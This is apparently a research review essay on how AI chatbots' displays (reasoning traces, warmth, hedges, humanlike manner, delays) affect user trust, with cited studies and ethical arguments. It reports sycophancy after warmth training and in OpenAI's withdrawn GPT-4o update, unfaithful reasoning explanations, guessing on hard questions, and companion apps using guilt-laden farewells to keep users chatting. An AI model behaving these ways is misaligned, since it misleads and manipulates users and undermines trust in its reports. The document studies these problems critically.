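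Hao and colleagues describe the omissions as concealment. Their experiment shows that the explanations were inaccurate, but it doesn't establish any intent to hide the cause. The percentages are low partly because the criterion excluded vague acknowledgments. The paper is inconsistent about whether the researchers asked the question only when the item was missing or after all 30,000 responses with an inserted thought. If they asked every time, DeepSeek-R1 often had to explain an omission it hadn't made.

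These results are compatible with those of Boppana and colleagues, because a blunt instruction planted in a trace can change a subjective list even if the model's own text about a recall question has no effect.

### Where "wait" comes from

The word "wait" is probably the most familiar sign of deliberation in reasoning traces. It became more frequent as DeepSeek trained an early version of R1 with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct final answers. Some observers took this as an "aha moment" in which the model learned to re-examine its work. *Inherited, Not Invented* (Kou, Hou and colleagues, 2026) traced the word through 120 versions of open models and found that it comes mainly from training data.

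In 18 cases, developers applied reinforcement learning directly to a model that didn't already use the word "wait". Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, yet 17 of the 18 models still almost never wrote the word. One of them improved from 10.8% to 91.4% and used it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. But when developers trained models that didn't already use "wait" on reasoning traces, 13 of 14 started using it.

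A word can come from training data and still be informative, just as people learn "um" from others and use it when they are unsure. Kou and colleagues tested this for "wait" by giving the model OLMo-3 the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recording whether the word appeared within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, "wait" followed 47.1% of the passages with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the figures were 73.7% and 25.4%.

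Suppose one passage in ten contains an error. For the model after reinforcement learning, a "wait" soon after a passage raises the probability that the passage contains an error from 10% to about 24%, while the absence of a "wait" lowers it to about 4%. For the same model before that training, the figures are about 21% and 7%. The word is therefore some evidence of an error, but how strong depends on the model and how its developers trained it. The test covered only arithmetic errors. A trace with many "waits" can still end in the right answer, because the model may go on to correct its errors.

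Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, found further evidence that the word "wait" has some connection to the model's computation. They divided the activations of a small version of DeepSeek-R1 into 32,768 features and identified those that most raised or lowered the probability of "wait". Strengthening or weakening some of these features changed the reasoning that followed, making the model start over, express uncertainty or move to a conclusion, depending on the feature. On 100 mathematics problems, strengthening three of the features left accuracy close to its original 81%, while strengthening a fourth reduced it to 61%.

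Displayed reasoning is thus partly informative. It contains real signs of uncertainty and sometimes the cause of an answer, along with text that has no effect on the answer. But most of this evidence comes from raw traces of open models and may not apply to the summaries that many users see.

### Training models to be warm

Experiments on users have mostly assumed that warmth changes a model's manner but not its accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, *Nature*, 2026) tested that assumption on five models: two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o.

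The researchers took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations with people. They had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing its meaning or facts. They then trained each model on the rewritten replies. They measured warmth automatically by comparing how well a text fitted after phrases such as "My friend said" and "The stranger said", and human raters also found the new replies warmer.

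Each model then answered questions from four tests, before and after the training.

| Test | What it covers | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| TruthfulQA | Resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Disinfo | Resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| TriviaQA | General knowledge | 4.9 |

The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. After allowing for differences between models and tests, the researchers estimated that warmth training raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The rise of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract is well above this average, so it doesn't represent the typical effect.

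The gap between warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the question came with a personal remark expressing sadness, and shrank to 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. Expressions of anger, happiness or closeness made no significant difference.

The warm models were also more likely to agree with users who were wrong. When a question included an incorrect belief, as in "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. The gap was 12.1 points when the question also expressed emotion. A message such as "I feel awful today, and I think ibuprofen is fine with my blood pressure tablets" has both features.

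### Other explanations for the errors

Any further training can damage a model, so the extra errors might have had nothing to do with warmth. Ibrahim and colleagues first checked whether the warm models had become less capable in general. These models scored about as well as the originals on a broad multiple-choice knowledge test and on school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only these standard tests would have missed most of the problem.

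Length was another possible cause, because the warm replies were shorter (734 characters on average, against 877) and shorter replies contained more errors. After the researchers adjusted for length, warmth training still raised the error rate by 6.99 points.

In the most informative control, "cold" training, the researchers had the replies in the same conversations rewritten in a direct, unemotional style, then trained three of the five models on the results. Changes in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall, and the cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. The training process alone is therefore unlikely to have caused the warm models' extra errors.

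The comparison is imperfect because warm and cold replies may differ in more than warmth. The cold version of GPT-4o also needed a lower learning rate, a setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. The researchers compared only 50 of the warm rewrites with the originals, so some of the others may have lost facts or caveats.

Developers can also make a model warmer with instructions instead of retraining. When Ibrahim and colleagues tried this with three models, accuracy sometimes fell, by as much as 14 points for Qwen-32b when users stated incorrect beliefs. But the effects were generally smaller than those of warmth training and varied across models and tests, so the evidence that warm instructions make a chatbot less accurate is weaker.

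Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models may learn the trade-off from human conversation, where people often soften the truth to be kind. If so, training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies by skilled therapists, might prevent the trade-off. The models they tested are old by late-2026 standards, and companies may use training methods that preserve accuracy better.

### Warmth, accuracy and trust together

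The *Nature* study didn't measure trust, because it had no users deciding whether to believe the answers. The worry that warm chatbots are both less accurate and more trusted combines its findings with other research. That research gives only limited support to the idea that they are more trusted, since a warmer manner did not raise trust overall in most of the chatbot experiments.

Warmth training could cause overtrust even if it doesn't raise trust. Suppose a chatbot is right 80% of the time and a user trusts it to exactly that degree. If warmth training reduces its accuracy to 72.6% and the user's trust doesn't change, the user now overtrusts it by 7.4 percentage points. To stay calibrated, the user would have to trust the warmer version less, but nothing in its manner shows that it is less accurate.

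An experiment could test the combined effect of a warm model's tone and its extra errors by giving people real answers from the original and warm versions of the same model. Half of the participants would see the answers as written, and the other half would see them rewritten in a neutral style. Comparing how often each group accepted right and wrong answers would separate the two effects.

### How often leading models guess

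Current models also differ greatly in how they handle questions they can't answer. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and declines the other 20, its rate is 20 out of 40, or 50%.

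In the fall of 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon had the lowest hallucination rates in the ranking, at 4% and 11%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but its scores imply a hallucination rate of about 69%, so a model can be accurate overall and still often guess when it doesn't know the answer.

The 69% figure follows from the benchmark's net score, which appears to be the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Fable 5.1's net score of 46 implies that about 22% of its responses were wrong and 10% were partial answers or refusals. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score of 54 and hallucination rate of 11% imply that about 59% of its responses were right, 5% were wrong, and more than a third were partial answers or refusals. When the models gave a full answer, Fable 5.1 was therefore right about 76% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon about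 93%. The questions are deliberately hard, so both models would do better on everyday ones.

A model can have a low hallucination rate without knowing much, since it could score 0% by declining every question. In an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis ranking, the lowest rate, 1%, belonged to a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B.

Rates from different tests aren't interchangeable. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI changed its hallucination figure for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2% on the day it launched the model. OpenAI said the changes were meant to give its best estimate of performance.

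Developers have had little incentive to reduce guessing. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced the benchmark, it noted that most tests reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones, which encourages a model to attempt every question. Google's models have since become an exception. In late 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led mainly because of its accuracy, while hallucination rates remained high, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

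### Whether a model's manner reveals its guesses

The clearest sign users have is how often a model declines to answer, but it is easy to misread. Someone who tried both models on hard questions might conclude that Gemini 4 Carbon was less capable, because it so often failed to give a full answer, and prefer Fable 5.1. That choice would be reasonable for someone who could check the answers and wanted as many right ones as possible, but a mistake for someone who planned to act on them without checking.

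Tone may reveal even less, since a fluent guess can look just like a fluent correct answer. The hallucination rate doesn't measure whether a wrong answer sounded warm, cautious or certain. Artificial Analysis measures how models communicate in a separate benchmark, which covers 30 personality traits and 21 other characteristics, regardless of whether the models are correct.

Researchers could compare the two sets of results to see whether models with a particular manner guess more often, though they would need to allow for chance findings among so many measures. A correlation across models would also be of limited use to someone using a single chatbot, who needs to know whether that model words its guesses differently from the answers it gets right.

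## Surveys and records of everyday use

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers chose the questions and watched people use a system for less than an hour. In everyday life, people ask about their own problems, can look up an answer elsewhere, and may return to the same chatbot for months. Conversation logs and surveys capture some of this, but the displays are rarely assigned at random, so it is hard to tell whether they caused any difference in trust.

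### Checking and challenging in real conversations

If hedges and reasoning traces make people more careful, users should more often question answers that contain them. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) looked for this pattern in 489,283 exchanges from about 98,000 conversations. Each exchange is a chatbot's answer and the user's next message. Some came from ShareChat, a collection of conversations users had shared publicly, and the rest from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations whose users had opted in.

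A language model labeled a user's reply "checking" if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as in "What is your source?", and "challenging" if the user disputed the answer or offered a different one. It labeled the reply "accepting" if the user carried on. The model excluded about a quarter of the exchanges, mostly because they contained no checkable claim or the reply was unrelated. Users checked or challenged 28.7% of the remaining answers. One person reviewed 200 replies with each label and agreed with 89% of the "checking" labels and 92% of the "challenging" ones, but nobody measured how many checks the model had missed.

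Biswas and Lin then compared answers with and without various displays, adjusting for topic, answer length, model and point in the conversation. Hedging was associated with slightly more checking. If answers without hedges drew 10 checks for every 100 acceptances, similar answers with hedges drew about 11. Suggestions to verify the answer were associated with about 23% more checking and 23% more challenging, relative to accepting. Partial refusals had the strongest association, with 83% more checking and about twice as much challenging.

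The hedging result fits the experiment in which "I'm not sure, but..." made people agree less often with a medical search engine. It doesn't support a causal claim, because models may hedge more on difficult or disputed questions, which users might check anyway. Several displays also tend to occur in the same answer, and the analysis examined each one separately.

Reasoning traces had no consistent association with whether users challenged or checked answers. After answers with a recorded trace, users in ShareChat leaned toward challenging, while users in WildChat leaned toward checking. The two collections contain different models and kinds of users, and users may not have read the recorded traces.

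Displays predicted users' next replies only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.55 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on the opening topic, the kind of request and the point in the conversation scored 0.59. Much of the questioning came from a small share of conversations. In conversations with at least five relevant replies, the most skeptical tenth of users questioned at least about 71% of the answers.

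About 32% of answers attributed something to research, reports or experts, but only 1.3% contained a web address. Both figures are rough, because the software that detected attributions was right about two thirds of the time in a small check, and the released records may lack links that users saw. Still, the gap suggests that chatbots often mention authorities without giving users anything to look up. A phrase like "studies show" takes no effort to produce, so it is a poor trustworthiness cue by Liao and Sundar's standard.

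Logs don't record what users privately believed. If someone reads that ibuprofen is safe with their tablets, phones a pharmacist to make sure, and then asks the chatbot for a soup recipe, the analysis counts them as accepting the answer. It counts someone who types "Are you sure?" as checking the answer, even if they believe whatever comes back. It excludes people who left without replying, whether satisfied or annoyed. No one established which answers were right, so the logs can't show whether users questioned the incorrect ones.

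### Human-likeness, capability and kinds of trust

Researchers can use surveys to ask people about trust directly. For *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) surveyed 173 Americans who used both ChatGPT and Google to search for information. They compared the 113 who used both every day with the 60 who used Google daily but ChatGPT only weekly or monthly.

| Average agreement (1–5) | Daily users of both | Daily users of Google only |
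|---|---|---|
| Google is trustworthy | 4.17 | 4.00 |
| ChatGPT is trustworthy | 4.30 | 3.47 |
| ChatGPT has a personality or humanlike qualities | 3.97 | 3.03 |
| Would prefer ChatGPT because it feels humanlike, even if it is sometimes wrong | 3.52 | 2.72 |

The groups differed significantly on every statement except the one about Google. Among daily users of both, 70% found ChatGPT trustworthy and humanlike. This survey can't establish causation either. A humanlike manner may increase trust, but people who trust ChatGPT for other reasons may use it more and come to see it as humanlike, or enthusiasts may rate it highly on everything. Yazan and colleagues leave the direction of causation open. In the six-country experiment, making a chatbot more humanlike did not raise trust overall, which is a reason to doubt that human-likeness explains much of the difference here.

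Yazan and colleagues suggest that people who use both tools may start with ChatGPT and verify its answers with Google, so the last row may not reflect a willingness to accept wrong answers. The researchers excluded nine people who used ChatGPT daily but not Google because the group was too small to analyze, yet overtrust may matter most for these users.

The paper's averages only partly support its abstract's claim that middle-aged adults use ChatGPT less but trust it more. People aged 30 to 40 trusted ChatGPT most (4.26), but those aged 40 to 55 trusted it least (3.79), slightly less than people under 30.

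A single question about trust also combines judgments that may have different causes. *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?* (Mao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured three: whether an assistant seems able, whether it seems honest and principled (integrity), and whether it seems to have the user's interests in mind (benevolence). The 270 participants, all American Reddit users, saw an AI assistant beside a post about COVID-19 vaccines. They believed the page was live, but the researchers had written or generated everything on it beforehand. The study was a randomized experiment with one brief encounter, so it resembles everyday use only in its setting.

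The assistant performed either one function (a summary) or three (a summary, topic tags and a fact-check), with or without a panel headed "Why this analysis". The researchers randomly assigned participants to these versions, so the study can support causal claims about their effects. People who saw three functions thought the assistant could do more. They did not trust it significantly more in any of the three senses of trust, or find it reliably more intelligent once the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. The explanation panel had no reliable effect on anything the study measured, although three quarters of the people shown it remembered it.

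The links among people's ratings are only correlations. People who found the assistant intelligent also tended to rate it higher on ability, integrity and benevolence, with the strongest link to ability. When Mao and colleagues controlled for perceived intelligence, people who saw the assistant as more humanlike rated it higher on benevolence, but not on ability or integrity. Similarly, in the financial-adviser experiment, perceived humanlikeness was more closely correlated with affective trust than with cognitive trust. Someone who calls a chatbot "almost human" may therefore mean that it seems to be on their side, without thinking that its drug advice is any better.

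### Goodbyes in companion apps

Companion apps offer friendship or romance with a chatbot, and their makers earn more when people keep chatting. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) audited how six of these apps respond when a user says goodbye. The researchers measured engagement (how long people stay and how much they write), not trust.

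GPT-4o played the user in what the abstract calls "1,200 real farewells". In each of 200 conversations per app, it exchanged four rounds of messages with a companion, and the researchers then sent a stock farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative, for example by appealing to guilt or hinting at something the user would miss.

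| App | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% |
| Talkie | 57.0% |
| Replika | 31.0% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The widely quoted average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation. The average across all six apps is 31%. The audit shows that such replies are common, but it doesn't show that companies wrote them on purpose. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to randomly chosen popular characters, whose clingy replies may have come from the characters' descriptions or from fiction in the model's training data.

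De Freitas and colleagues tested the replies by having 1,161 people chat with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and then send a farewell. After a plain goodbye from Jessie, people stayed for 16 seconds on average and sent 0.23 further messages. When Jessie instead wrote that there was "one more thing" to say before they left, they stayed for 98 seconds and sent 3.6 messages. Four other manipulative replies, including "Please don't leave, I need you!", had smaller effects. This part of the research was randomized, so it shows that the replies caused people to stay longer.

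Further analysis suggested that people stayed out of curiosity after the "one more thing" message and out of anger after the more forceful ones, rather than because they were enjoying themselves. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the person repeated that they were leaving. One wrote, "You can't stop me." Many were polite, much like the participants who found it hard to tell the egg-dropping robot that it hadn't got the job. A company that counted only messages would record all of these conversations as successes.

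In the last experiment, people read one of the farewells and said how likely they would be to abandon the app. The possessive replies made them say they were more likely to leave, but the "one more thing" message, which had kept people chatting longest, had no more of this effect than a neutral goodbye. None of the experiments tested whether people would believe what Jessie wrote on other subjects.

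### An update that users liked

An AI system's manner can raise engagement and user approval without making the system more reliable. OpenAI found this with approval in April 2025, when it released a new version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and withdrew it within days. The model had become sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily. By the company's account, it also validated doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

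OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. During reinforcement learning, the company scores a model's responses with several reward signals and trains the model to favor the kinds of responses that score higher. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

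Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated tests also looked good, but none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was "the wrong call". The company began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

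OpenAI is describing its own mistake here, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. The update combined several changes, so the account doesn't establish how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. It is still good evidence that users can approve of a model that its developer considers worse. Users can press thumbs-up as soon as they see an answer they like, often before they know whether it is right.

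OpenAI's shorter first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. It adds that ChatGPT's default personality "deeply affects the way you experience and trust it". Neither statement reports a measurement of trust, so the episode shows only that people in the trial liked the agreeable version, not that users trusted it more.

### Warmth over four weeks

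*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well such first impressions last. The researchers adjusted a Llama model's internal activations to produce versions ranging from cold and formal to relationship-seeking, and randomly assigned 2,028 British adults among them. Participants talked to their version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks.

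At first, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because people tired of the warm versions and grew to like the cold ones. They never found the warm versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term preferences like those developers use in training overstate how much people will like such behavior in the long run.

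The results for attachment were different. People who used a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also scored slightly higher on reliance, by 2.7 points out of 100, when asked about acting on the AI's advice, using its information and wanting to discuss problems with it. Since people were assigned to versions at random, the warmer manner probably caused these differences. But nobody checked whether the advice was good, so the study can't show whether the extra reliance was a mistake.

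### Learning a system's error rate

Experience could also correct trust more usefully, by teaching people how often a system is wrong. The clearest evidence that they can learn this still comes from controlled experiments. In *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026), 200 people saw an AI's answers to 50 visual puzzles, along with its stated confidence in each answer. They guessed whether each answer was right and found out immediately. Participants in one group, whose AI was overconfident, accepted 62% of its wrong answers in their first ten trials. In their last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones.

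Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If the AI states confidence *c*, the user gives the answer a probability *v* of being right, where

log(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × log(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the user's baseline trust and *w* is the weight they give to the stated confidence. After each answer, *b* changes by a learning rate times (*g* − *v*), where *g* is 1 if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. A similar rule updates *w*. If the learning rate is 0.1 and the user thought a wrong answer was 80% likely to be right, *b* falls by 0.08.

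The rule also suggests why users can fail to learn from experience. A user who never finds out that the answer was wrong has no *g* to learn from. One who assumes it was right will treat *g* as 1, so *b* will rise by 0.02 and the error will increase their trust.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens without feedback. Students answered reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, it argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the student had given with great confidence. The table shows how often the chatbot changed the student's mind.

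| | Chatbot had been right four times | Chatbot had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Students learned the correct answers | 67% | 21% |
| Students did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

The chatbot's record made a large difference when students received feedback, but no significant difference when they didn't. In two earlier experiments, the chatbot persuaded about 90% of students who were unsure of their own answer and received no feedback, whatever its record. Among unsure students who did receive feedback, a chatbot that had just been wrong four times still persuaded 61%.

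Students' trust in these experiments was high from the first conversation and fell only when they learned of errors. Learning from experience also misled students, as the 67% figure shows, because a good record made them more willing to accept a wrong answer. The exact rates probably don't apply to ordinary use, since the chatbot was instructed to argue for falsehoods and the students had only five short conversations with it.

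Programmers get more feedback than most users, since faulty code often fails when they run it. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) reports that their use of AI tools was rising in 2025 while their trust in the output was falling. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 84% of respondents used or planned to use such tools, up from 76% a year earlier, and that 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy while 33% trusted it. Falling trust is what one would expect if people learn from errors. But the survey doesn't follow the same people from year to year, so the fall may partly reflect newer, more skeptical users.

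Elsewhere, errors are easier to miss. A patient who takes ibuprofen on a chatbot's bad advice may feel better within the hour and never notice that their blood pressure has risen. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), beginners used ChatGPT to make charts that had 2.4 design flaws on average, yet they rated their confidence in its output at 3.73 out of 5. Some trusted the charts because they looked clear. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people who trusted a chatbot more were less likely to reach the right answer when its first answer was wrong.

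Noticing an error doesn't always change what people do. Rhonda, an American business owner interviewed for *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), asked a chatbot to prepare a presentation for investors on a short deadline, and the episode almost embarrassed her in front of them. She still valued the chatbot because she felt it had raised her from 60% of her potential to over 80%. She would appear as a loyal user in a company's usage figures, whether or not she would trust the chatbot with another presentation.

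## Ethical arguments about trust-building displays

Most people who use a chatbot know it is a machine. Philosophers disagree about whether a "Thinking" panel or an expression of sympathy can still deceive these users, and about how much it matters if it does.

### Knowing that it is a machine

The philosophers Tom Sorell and Heather Draper consider a robot's design deceptive only if it misleads people into believing the robot is a real human or animal, according to Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*. By that standard, a chatbot that openly presents itself as AI deceives almost nobody. Coeckelbergh (2017), in *How to describe and evaluate “deception” phenomena*, compares the illusions machines create to stage magic, in which the audience takes part. Sharkey and Sharkey accept the comparison for audiences who know something about robotics,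 but not for young children or people with cognitive impairments.

The comparison suits sympathy better than delays. Someone who is sure that machines have no feelings won't take "I'm so sorry you're in pain" as a report of a feeling. But a user who knows that a chatbot is a machine can't tell from that alone whether "Thinking" means a computation is still running. In some products it does, so a user can reasonably believe it.

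Disclosure is worthwhile, but users who believe it may still respond emotionally to the system. Schwitzgebel and Sebo (2025), in *The Emotional Alignment Design Policy*, imagine a machine with an expressive face, an expressive voice and a label reading "I am not sentient". A user might believe the label and still feel that the machine is sentient. Chavan, Cenaj and colleagues (2025), in *Feeling Machines*, write that people who are fully aware they are using AI can still become deeply attached to it.

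### Three kinds of robotic deception

Danaher, in *Robot Betrayal* (2020), counts a robot's signal as deceptive if it violates the expectations people normally attach to such signals and serves some ulterior purpose, either the robot's own or someone else's. Danaher divides these signals by what they are about:

- External state deception is a false signal about the world, such as a chatbot's claim that studies support its advice when no such studies exist.
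- Superficial state deception is a signal of a capacity or inner state that the system lacks. Critics would put sympathy from an unfeeling program here.
- Hidden state deception conceals a capacity or state that the system has. One example is a robot that turns its eyes away while a concealed camera keeps recording.

Danaher thinks external state deception raises no new ethical problem. If a medical robot misleads patients about their health to sell them treatment, the deception is wrong for the same reasons it would be if a doctor did it.

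Many critics object most to superficial state deception. The sociologist Sherry Turkle, for example, writes that "simulated feeling is never feeling". Danaher replies that most cases of it are not deception. He bases this on "ethical behaviorism", the view that outward behavior is the best evidence we have for deciding how to treat others. For example, people can't inspect their partners' feelings, so they judge those feelings by what their partners do. The view is about evidence, not about what minds are made of.

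Danaher argues that no other evidence should override the evidence of consistent behavior. Some people lack much of the usual brain tissue yet behave normally, and nobody concludes that their affection is fake. In his view, a user is entitled to treat a robot as a friend if it consistently behaves like one in all the ways that matter.

Many displays don't meet these conditions. Eyes painted on a robot don't show that it can see. A chatbot that promises to be more careful and then repeats the same mistake is inconsistent, so its apology could be deceptive even by Danaher's standard.

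Language models are a hard case for ethical behaviorism. Developers train them on human writing, so the models can produce sympathetic sentences whether or not they feel anything. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "linguistic pareidolia" for the tendency to perceive a mind behind such text, much as people see faces in clouds. A human partner's expressions of affection are better evidence of feeling, because no company trained the partner to produce them.

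Ethical behaviorism also doesn't justify an invented delay. Danaher's argument depends on nobody being able to observe another's inner states directly, but an engineer can check a log to see whether the model has finished its answer. A "Thinking" timer shown during such a delay suggests work that isn't happening and hides an answer that is ready, so it combines superficial and hidden state deception.

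Danaher considers hidden state deception the most serious kind because it can amount to betrayal. Friends and relatives owe one another a loyalty that buyers and sellers don't. A company that markets a robot as a friend should accept the duties of friendship, which secret recording would violate. Danaher recommends asking whose purposes a robot's signals serve. He calls this the "Cyrano de Bergerac" question, after the play in which one man writes love letters for another to pass off as his own. When a companion app pleads with a user not to leave, the plea may serve to protect the company's revenue.

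### Harm without intent

Sharkey and Sharkey's position conflicts with Danaher's argument, which they don't discuss. They define deception by the false belief it produces, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, the edible viceroy butterfly unintentionally deceives birds, which avoid it because it looks like the inedible monarch. Some people with dementia come to believe that a doll is a real baby and give up their beds so that it can sleep. By this definition, anyone who believes that a current robot cares about them is deceived, even if its designers only meant to entertain.

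Sharkey and Sharkey think such deception is wrong when it harms individuals or society, but they don't condemn all of it. They describe two groups of risks. First, people who think a robot cares about them may confide in it without realizing that a company could use what they say to sell them things. Their relatives may also visit less often, assuming that the robot provides enough companionship. Second, people who overestimate a robot's understanding may put it in charge of children, although it might not distinguish a child using scissors for a craft project from one poking them into a toaster.

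On this view, developers share responsibility for harm they should have foreseen, so a lack of intent doesn't excuse them. Liao and Sundar's test of a warranted cue leaves that excuse open, because its truthfulness condition depends on what the creator intended.

A standard based on harm needs evidence of harm, and some of Sharkey and Sharkey's evidence is very indirect. They cite children in Romanian orphanages and infant monkeys raised with artificial mothers, both cases of extreme deprivation. These cases support a warning against leaving babies with robots for long periods, but they are weak evidence about an adult who talks to a chatbot for an hour a day. Sharkey and Sharkey acknowledge that some of the risks are speculative and point out that direct experiments on children would be unethical.

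Which false belief does the most harm also depends on how people use the system. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more emotion to it were, if anything, slightly less likely to take it. These are correlations, but they suggest that when someone asks about ibuprofen, a false sign of thought may be riskier than a false sign of sorrow. In a companion app, false signs of feeling may well do more harm.

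Another possible harm is to autonomy. Freire and colleagues summarize an argument by Marchegiani that false beliefs about a chatbot's human attributes lead users to apply social norms that don't fit, so their actions stop reflecting what they really want. The man who felt bad about refusing the egg-dropping robot a job may be an example, though he may not have held any false belief. Damiano and Dumouchel, two philosophers whom Danaher discusses, argue that humanlike cues can trigger emotional reactions without a false belief, and conclude that the cues needn't be deceptive. But if they are right about the psychology, giving users accurate information won't stop the reactions, which is a reason to look at the design itself.

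### The dispute over positive friction

Positive friction is a deliberate slowdown meant to help the user, for example by encouraging reflection. After finding that people rated delayed answers as more thoughtful, Tan and colleagues suggested that designers adjust delay rather than simply minimize it. A system would answer simple questions quickly and moral dilemmas more slowly, to suit their gravity.

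The argument that pauses give users time to reflect responds to a real problem. Freire and colleagues cite three experiments by Shaw and Nave, with 1,372 participants, in which people could consult an AI assistant on reasoning questions. Faulty advice made them less accurate than people without an assistant, yet consulting the assistant made them more confident. Tan told Washington Square News that it is "not good" when responses come so fast that people don't read them. ScienceBlog's *Why a Slower AI Might Actually Feel Smarter to You* points out that a pause might give users time to reread their question or plan the next one.

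Another argument for delaying a chatbot's answers is that serious questions call for a pause. Tan's co-author Wen Yin compared an instant answer to a friend who gives advice "without even thinking about it". But a friend's pause is informative because the friend is usually thinking. If the friend had decided at once and then waited nine seconds to answer, the pause would be misleading. A defender could reply that people also pause out of tact, and that a chatbot might do the same before answering a message about a death. That defense would be fair if users took the delay as good manners, but some of Tan and colleagues' participants thought the system was thinking.

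The technology writer Elgan (2026), in *AI researchers want AI to fake “thinking”*, calls the proposal unethical because it would encourage a false belief that the researchers should correct, and wants answers to appear as fast as possible. The objection to faking effort is sound, but Elgan overstates the case by writing that the researchers want slow responses "to make people trust the answer more". Trust ratings in the experiment stayed about the same, and Tan told Washington Square News that it raises ethical questions if a designer can make a model seem more powerful just by slowing it down.

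Elgan adds that if delays were more random, people might learn that AI doesn't think as they do. But random delays would hide real differences in how long a model works. It would be better to show when the model is working and when it has finished.

Much of the dispute over deliberate delays disappears once designers separate delays that give the user something to do from those that only make the answer seem more carefully considered. Suppose a chatbot already has its answer to a question about ibuprofen. It could display "Thinking" for nine seconds, which gives the user nothing to check, or it could display "Before you read this, find the name of your blood pressure tablets". The second message is true, and it prepares the user to check whether the answer applies to those tablets.

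One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that the company explains the delay on screen. A request to find the tablets would work just as well with the explanation, but a message saying "We are holding back a finished answer so that it seems more thoughtful" would probably ruin the delay's effect.

The evidence that people use an empty pause to reflect is mixed, and few of Tan and colleagues' participants described doing so. A pause may be most useful just before an action that is hard to undo. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) mention periodic time-outs in which a user reviews and authorizes what an assistant is about to do, such as making a payment.

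### What a humanlike manner is good for

Many humanlike displays have uses other than raising trust. Conversation is a familiar way to ask for things, so people need little instruction to use a chatbot. Typing dots show that the system has received a message, and the egg-dropping robot used its voice to signal when people should hold out a hand. A spoken answer helps someone who can't easily read a screen, and a natural voice may be more pleasant to listen to for an hour than a flat one.

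Comfort is also a real benefit. Sharkey and Sharkey, who worry about deception more than most, cite evidence that robot pets such as Paro, a robot seal, can improve the health and well-being of vulnerable people. They oppose requiring a robot to keep reminding its user that it has no emotions, because the reminders might spoil this comfort and might not prevent attachment.

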